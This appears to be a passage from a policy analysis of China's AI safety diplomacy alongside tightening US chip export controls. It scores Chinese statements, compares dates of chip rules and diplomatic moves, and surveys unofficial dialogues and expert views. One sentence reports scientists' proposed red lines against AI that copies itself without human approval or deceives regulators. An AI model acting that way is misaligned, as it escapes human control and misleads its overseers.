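These differences do not affect the score, because all four versions name the United States. They would greatly affect a measure of hostility based on word counts, since "suppression" appears in only one version. For the same reason, it is risky to treat a shift from "firm" to "stern" between two English readouts as a diplomatic signal before checking whether the Chinese changed.

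### Date, audience or speaker

Chinese ministries consistently responded bluntly to the chip rules. They accused the United States of "technological bullying" in 2022, violating market principles in 2023 and abusing export controls in 2025, and they answered the memory chip rule of December 2024 with a ban on mineral exports to the United States. All of these responses would score 3. Some of the contrast with the AI texts arises because a spokesperson answering a question about an American rule can hardly avoid naming the United States.

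The timing of the chip rules does not explain the AI scores well. The two statements that score 3 came nearly seven months and 13 months after the most recent major round of rules. The AI statements made soon after a round were milder. China's ethics paper came 40 days after the first rule and scores 2, and Wu's speech at Bletchley came 15 days after the second and scores 1. At the first meeting of the Group of Friends, the day after the memory chip rule, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, made his usual call for an open and non-discriminatory environment, which would also score 1 based on the published account.

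Statements from the same occasion allow a better comparison because the chip rules were the same. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's resolution, which scores 1. Fu then told reporters that the proposed US investment rule would divide the world over AI standards and regulation, and called on the United States to lift "these sanctions", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. His remarks would score 3. The foreign ministry's 2024 action plan and Wang's speech are also two points apart, and the Shanghai plan and Li's speech are one point apart.

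In all three cases, China used milder language in a document it wanted other governments to support, and sharper language when an official spoke for China alone. The speaker's rank or ministry cannot explain the difference in tone on 1 July, because Fu had presented the resolution himself. He could criticise Washington at a press conference without anyone's agreement, but the United States would probably not have co-sponsored the resolution if the text had named it.

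The speaker's role may still affect the tone in some cases. Wu and Zheng addressed British audiences ten days apart, and Zheng, the diplomat, was slightly harsher than Wu, the science official. But Wu was a guest at an international summit and Zheng had a newspaper column to himself, so the setting could also explain the difference.

State media criticized the US much more harshly than the diplomats did. Nineteen minutes after posting its news report on the Geneva talks, Global Times published an opinion piece, *US needs to abandon hypocrisy in AI cooperation with China* (2024). It attributed American talk of a China threat to "a pathological mind-set" and called suppressing China while expecting its cooperation an "unrealistic fantasy". The piece was in English, so Beijing was not reserving its harshest language for readers at home. The Communist Party owns Global Times, but the newspaper's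 opinion pieces do not commit the government.

Audience therefore explains the scores better than date or speaker, provided that audience includes anyone whose agreement China needed. Both 3s in the table come from China's own accounts of meetings with American officials, where naming the United States was natural and nobody else had to approve the text. However, the November 2026 readout from Shenzhen also followed a meeting with Americans and contains no complaint.

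The scores of China's written proposals fall somewhat over time. The ethics paper and the Initiative score 2, while the later resolution and two action plans score 1, 0 and 1. One would expect the opposite if tighter controls had made Chinese AI policy more hostile. By 2024 China was asking other governments to sponsor its texts and join its programmes, which gave it a reason to drop wording that might put them off. The action plans also consist mostly of tasks, so they have less room for grievances than a statement of principles.

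### Stock phrases and softened drafts

China kept using the sharper wording, however. It submitted the 2023 Initiative again for a UN commission's meeting on 17 November 2025, under the title *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). The meeting came less than three weeks after the Busan truce, but the submission was more likely the work of an official who needed a text on AI and used the one Xi had already approved than a critical response to the thaw.

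Such reuse makes a single complaint weak evidence of how Beijing felt that month. The first three texts are also not really independent, because the same idea, and sometimes the same phrase, passed from one to the next. A new accusation is more informative, and so is the absence of an old one from a text that normally includes it. Wu's omission of the complaint at Bletchley is a good example, if he did omit it.

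No published study appears to have scored Chinese AI statements in this way. An analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, supports part of the result. It found that the Chinese readout from Lima attributed remarks to Xi unusually directly, with first-person passages that might have come straight from his speech, but that the passage on "small yard, high fence" policies was close to Beijing's standard talking points. Xi's most prominent complaint about the controls in these years was therefore largely a standard one. Bill Drexel, however, thought the line about equal rights in Wu's Bletchley speech alluded to the chip restrictions. If it did, a score of 1 understates what Wu meant.

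With only 11 texts, a few doubtful scores can change the results. If Wang's warning about hegemony and Li's about an exclusive game each scored 1, the number of texts that criticise other countries would fall from seven to five. The gap between Wang's speech and the plan he announced would shrink to one point, and the gap in Shanghai would disappear. Fu's press conference would still score two points higher than the resolution he was presenting.

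The resolution's low score is also partly due to other countries. China's blunter 2021 resolution drew 53 votes against. This one had to satisfy more than 140 sponsors, including the United States, the target of China's complaints, so its score of 1 reflects what they could all accept. Fu's remarks to reporters that day are a better guide to what China would have written alone.

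## Did engagement shrink or hold? The cases compared

China's complaints did not grow sharper as the controls tightened, but it could still have taken part less often. The dates allow a rough test of that. Of the 11 main rounds of chip rules between October 2022 and December 2025, eight tightened the controls on China and three relaxed them. The first four in the table are presumably the four expansions under Biden mentioned in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

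A "move" is a dated act by the Chinese government on the risks or governance of AI, whether in talks with the United States, at an AI summit, at the UN, in a forum on military AI, or in an event or proposal of China's own. "Signed" includes endorsing or co-sponsoring a text and agreeing to a joint statement. Each event is dated by its first day, and several acts in one place in the same week count as one move. Preparatory meetings, votes on other countries' resolutions and dealings with third countries do not count.

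| Round of chip rules | Nearest Chinese move before | Days | Nearest Chinese move after | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022: first chip limits | Paper on autonomous weapons, July 2022 (military AI, proposed) | 68–98 | Ethics paper (UN, proposed) | 40 |
| 17 Oct 2023: density limit | Security Council meeting (UN, attended) | 91 | Global AI Governance Initiative (own, proposed) | 1 |
| 2 Dec 2024: memory limit | Lima statement (US talks, signed) | 16 | Group of Friends (UN, hosted) | 1 |
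| 13 Jan 2025: diffusion rule | Group of Friends (UN, hosted) | 41 | Paris summit (AI summit, signed) | 28 |
| 25 Mar 2025: 80 Entity List additions | Paris summit (AI summit, signed) | 43 | Second workshop (own, hosted) | 48 |
| Apr 2025: H20 sales barred | Paris summit (AI summit, signed) | About 60 | Second workshop (own, hosted) | About 30 |
| 13 May 2025: Huawei chip guidance | Second workshop (own, hosted) | 1 | Shanghai action plan (own, proposed) | 74 |
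| 14 Jul 2025: H20 sales allowed | Second workshop (own, hosted) | 63 | Shanghai action plan (own, proposed) | 12 |
| 29 Sep 2025: subsidiaries rule | Security Council meeting (UN, attended) | 5 | Third workshop (own, hosted) | 21 |
| 30 Oct 2025: subsidiaries rule suspended | Third workshop (own, hosted) | 10 | Xi promotes WAICO in Gyeongju (own, proposed) | 2 |
| 8 Dec 2025: H200 sales allowed | Xi promotes WAICO in Gyeongju (own, proposed) | 37 | None by 31 December | – |

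The two moves that came one day after a rule look most like reactions, but China must have prepared both beforehand.

The gaps also depend on what counts as a move. Executive Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called for international cooperation on AI safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025, eight days after the diffusion rule, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. Counting speeches at general economic meetings would cut the gap after that rule from 28 days to eight.

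### How often the dates would match by chance

Washington issued so many rounds, especially in 2025, that a Chinese move on a random date would often have landed near one. Of the 1,188 days from 1 October 2022 to 31 December 2025, 496 (42%) fall within 30 days of at least one of the 11 rounds. Each round has a 61-day window, and days shared by two windows count only once. For example, the memory rule's window runs from 2 November 2024 to 1 January 2025 and the diffusion rule's from 14 December to 12 February, so together they cover 103 days, not 122. The exact day of the April 2025 restriction does not affect the total, because the March and May windows already cover its whole window.

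China made 22 moves in the period, and 11 of them (50%) fell within 30 days of a round. If the two sets of dates were unrelated, about nine would fall that close on average. With 22 random dates, 11 or more would fall that close about 28% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A narrower or wider choice of rounds gives a similar result:

| Rounds counted | Days within 30 days of a round | Chinese moves within 30 days of a round |
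|---|---|---|
| The four main rounds under Biden | 17% | 27% (6 of 22) |
| All 11 | 42% | 50% (11 of 22) |
| All 11 and four smaller measures from spring 2024 | 50% | 64% (14 of 22) |

China's international AI safety engagements were slightly more common around the dates of US chip rules than at other times, and at least six came in the month after a tightening. China therefore did not pull back whenever the US acted. This does not mean the controls encouraged China to engage, because the two governments follow similar calendars.

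The UN General Assembly opens its annual session in September and deals with many of its resolutions in the following months. Asia-Pacific leaders hold their summit in October or November, and the American and Chinese presidents met around it in 2023, 2024 and 2025. September to December makes up 39% of the period but contains 12 of China's 22 moves and six of BIS's 11 rounds. Two sets of events that both peak in autumn will often fall close together even if neither affects the other.

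Summer can be just as crowded with meetings. Tanner and colleagues describe a period of about six weeks in 2026 that included a G7 summit with AI executives, the first UN dialogue on AI governance, two other UN technology meetings in Geneva and preparations for the Shanghai conference.

Even a much closer match between the dates would not show that the chip rules caused China's moves, or failed to prevent them. Governments commit to meetings long in advance. China said in a joint statement with France on 6 May 2024, eight months before the diffusion rule, that it was willing to attend the Paris summit (Concordia AI, *The State of AI Safety in China*, 2024). News of a rule often leaks, so Beijing may react before the official date. A summit can also affect the timing of a rule, if Washington waits until the summit is over to issue it. A trade truce or an election can change both chip policy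 and diplomacy. Above all, nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. It might have engaged more, even if it still engaged often with them in place.

### The official channels

The same 22 moves, sorted by channel, show where activity rose and fell:

| Channel | Oct–Dec 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks with the United States | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AI summits | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
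| United Nations | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Military AI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| China's own events and proposals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

China's AI safety engagement with the United States consisted of three steps: the Woodside agreement, the Geneva talks and the Lima statement. All three fell within a year and a day, with none before or after. The engagement began after two rounds of chip controls, so the controls did not prevent it from starting.

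American explanations of why the US–China AI channel lapsed mostly concern causes other than the chip controls. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the China specialist Ryan Hass calls the 2024 Geneva talks "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the channel did not survive the change of president because diplomats and White House staff ran it, and neither government had assigned it to a body with both the ability to test advanced models and authority over them. The controls may still have done some damage, since China used the Geneva meeting to object to them.

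China's engagement held at the AI summits. It signed the joint statements in 2023 and 2025, and attended without signing in 2024. Its recorded actions at the UN peaked in 2024, when it was promoting its own resolution and programme. They fell to one in 2025, but that count omits its support for the UN's scientific panel, so the actual decline was smaller.

China endorsed the summit text on military AI in 2023, but in 2024 it attended the summit without endorsing that year's text. The series held no summit in 2025. Of the declines in engagement, this one best fits Tong Zhao's idea that China was protesting the controls, but his other explanation, that China feared scrutiny, fits at least as well.

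China also dealt directly with American allies, in cases not included in the table. In their 2024 statement, China and France praised the Bletchley Declaration and promised to deepen their discussions on governing AI. The following year, China opened its formal AI dialogue with Britain. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the Chinese ambassador, Zheng Zeguang, urged international cooperation on AI a few days before the dialogue and warned that "some in the UK" risked overstretching the concept of national security.

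### Unofficial dialogues

One dialogue between Americans and Chinese began before the first chip rule and continued through the later ones. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began discussing AI and national security in October 2019. They had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), and 11 by January 2025, according to a Brookings transcript (2025). The 12th took place in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, a month after the diffusion rule. The two institutions held three rounds in the year to February 2025, a faster pace than before, while the controls were tightening.

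The work is slow and detailed. One group compares the words each country uses for AI in official documents, so that when American and Chinese officials discuss "autonomy", each knows what the other means. Early on, the Tsinghua experts proposed 64 terms and the Brookings experts 42, and they reached a joint interpretation of 25. In Munich they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Another group works through scenarios in which armies use AI, to find where a crisis might start and how to control it. The Chinese team includes two retired senior colonels.

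China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that the dialogue has lasted because private foundations pay for it. Climate talks depended on backing from political leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew that backing in his first term. But Li finds that there is no procedure for bringing the glossary into the American standards agency's work. Western researchers also can't always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving an independent view or the government's.

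The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more scientists than security experts. Participants first met near Oxford in October 2023, the month the US issued its second round of chip rules, and later in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At each meeting, they try to agree on a public statement. In Beijing, they proposed red lines against AI that copies itself without human approval, helps develop weapons or deceives regulators.

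The London statement of 2026 warned that within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In Beijing that May, Bessent had raised much the same worry about non-state actors, so the scientists and the governments were by then discussing similar dangers.

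Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, only two of them mainly about the most advanced systems. Most participants were experts on foreign policy and the military. By September 2026 it counted 12, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but they suggest growth. Some meetings took place at about the same time as official ones. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that US and Chinese experts met in Thailand around the time of the Geneva talks.

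Unofficial delegates could also discuss what American officials had refused to negotiate. Former officials and experts discussed both semiconductors and AI at a dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Trump and Xi were agreeing their truce in Busan at the same time.

Established dialogues can survive while ordinary contact gets harder. Xiao Qian (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. Xiao, who helps run the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, wants researchers to be able to take part without fearing that it will make later travel or exchanges harder.

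### Joint research papers

Co-authorship is another measure of contact, but the data can't yet show how the controls affected AI safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, though most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. China kept that position through 2022, where the comparison ends because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. That is less than three months after the first chip rule, and papers published in those months rested on earlier work.

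The *AI safety* page of the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, lists 11,829 papers with an American author between 2019 and 2024, up 66%, and 6,772 with a Chinese author, up 365%. The Observatory defines AI safety very broadly and uses a computer model to identify the papers, which introduces some errors. The page also gives no count of papers with both American and Chinese authors, so cooperation could have declined even as Chinese safety research grew rapidly.

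More recent figures cover AI as a whole. Will Knight of WIRED analysed papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that American and Chinese laboratories collaborated on 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7%) in 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. Collaboration changed little in a year of frequent new chip rules, but two conferences are too few to establish a trend, and few of the papers are likely to be about safety.

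The amount of joint research also varies by subject. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) reports more than 46,000 joint US–Chinese papers on AI in a decade, more than any other pair of countries. In research on AI bias, however, *Whose fairness?* (2026) finds only 13, fewer than the US produced with Britain (29), Canada (17) or Germany (14). Across all the sciences, joint work between the US and China has started to decline, according to the Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*. The chip rules can't fully explain this decline, since most scientists don't need restricted chips.

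### Four readings of the record

The simplest reading is that engagement held. China made more moves in 2024 and 2025 than in the first 15 months of the controls, and it announced no withdrawal from an AI forum after any of the 11 rounds. Kimmel's examples of broken-off talks involve other kinds of crisis: Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, the NATO bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, and a collision between a US military plane and a Chinese jet.

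Chinese and American views of AI's dangers also stayed fairly close. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents, collected after two rounds of chip controls, and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy.

A critic can reply that most of the 22 moves required very little of China. Two were summits in Seoul where it declined to endorse the main text, and three were workshops for a few dozen officials. A government could attend steadily with no intention of accepting limits on its own AI.

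Others would say that engagement shrank where it mattered most, between the US and Chinese governments. Only these two countries could compare notes on the most powerful models, but their governments held one working meeting on AI in more than three years, and seminars in Shanghai could not make up for that. The loss was real, but the evidence suggests that Washington was more responsible for it than Beijing, since the Trump administration had little interest in such talks in 2025.

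A third reading is that China moved its engagement to forums it could shape. One of its five moves in 2023 was its own event or proposal, compared with four of six in 2025, when it also proposed WAICO. This reading fits the 2025 record better than the others do, but the counts are small, and two of those four moves were workshops. Some of the shift was also not China's choice, because Western governments had kept it out of their network of safety institutes. China still attended the Paris summit and opened talks with Britain, which suggests it was adding forums more than leaving them.

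The fourth reading is that China used AI diplomacy to contest the controls, but its complaints look more like a regular part of its engagement than the reason for it. The best evidence for this reading is China's objection in Geneva and the business clause in its UN resolution, and Zheng's warning in London also supports it. But China was already making the same complaint before the first rule, and a government whose main aim was to attack the controls would have had little reason to co-sponsor the American resolution on safe AI.

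### What experts would do about the controls

The May 2026 agreement to resume talks started an argument among American specialists about whether chip controls help or hurt such talks. The news site Domino Theory set out the main positions. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions. He would hold narrow talks on safety while tightening the controls to give the United States the largest possible lead. In his view, the United States could then decide which AI rules it thinks best and press China to adopt them. He thinks the two countries could still cooperate even if the United States escalated the controls.

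Anthropic, which makes Mythos, also wants tighter controls. In a policy memo that month, it argued that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and spend less time on safety, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Bessent agrees that the talks depend on an American lead, but he did not say how much the controls contribute to that lead.

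McGuire's claim that tighter controls don't rule out cooperation is consistent with the timeline, since China continued to engage after each tightening. His belief that a larger US lead would bring better agreements remains untested. The Lima statement, the clearest agreement of these years, covered something China was probably going to do anyway.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, objects that Anthropic never explains how deeper safety talks would survive the diplomatic damage from tighter controls. He expects such talks to become harder if Washington publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying. China's attendance record can't refute this, because Triolo is concerned with how much participants will share at the meetings. The exchange of grievances at the Geneva meeting gives his view some support.

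Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in return for a safety pact. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and argues that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. But Beijing may not want the chips enough to make that trade, since it has discouraged purchases of those Washington cleared, though relief on high-bandwidth memory might be worth more to it. The United States also could not take back the chips if China later broke its promise.

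MacCarthy and Schonander reject any such exchange. They want technical officials to meet regularly and share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without either side having to give something up. These meetings would not cover the controls. They also say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI by other means, such as pressing China to stop releasing open models.

Chinese scholars put more weight on trust. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. About ten weeks after Xiao made this request, BIS issued its remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing clear aims for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to set much of the agenda.

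Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity. According to AI Safety China, she says China would exchange testing methods but not accept being "folded passively" into rules Washington wrote alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on cloud services, open-source models or scientific exchange. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and writing more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks.

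Americans who have negotiated with China expect less from talks than those who meet Chinese experts unofficially. Kimmel asked seven former US officials, and six people from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work, to rate 12 possible topics for talks. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both samples were very small and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts. The groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, and differed mainly over whether the two governments could manage it.
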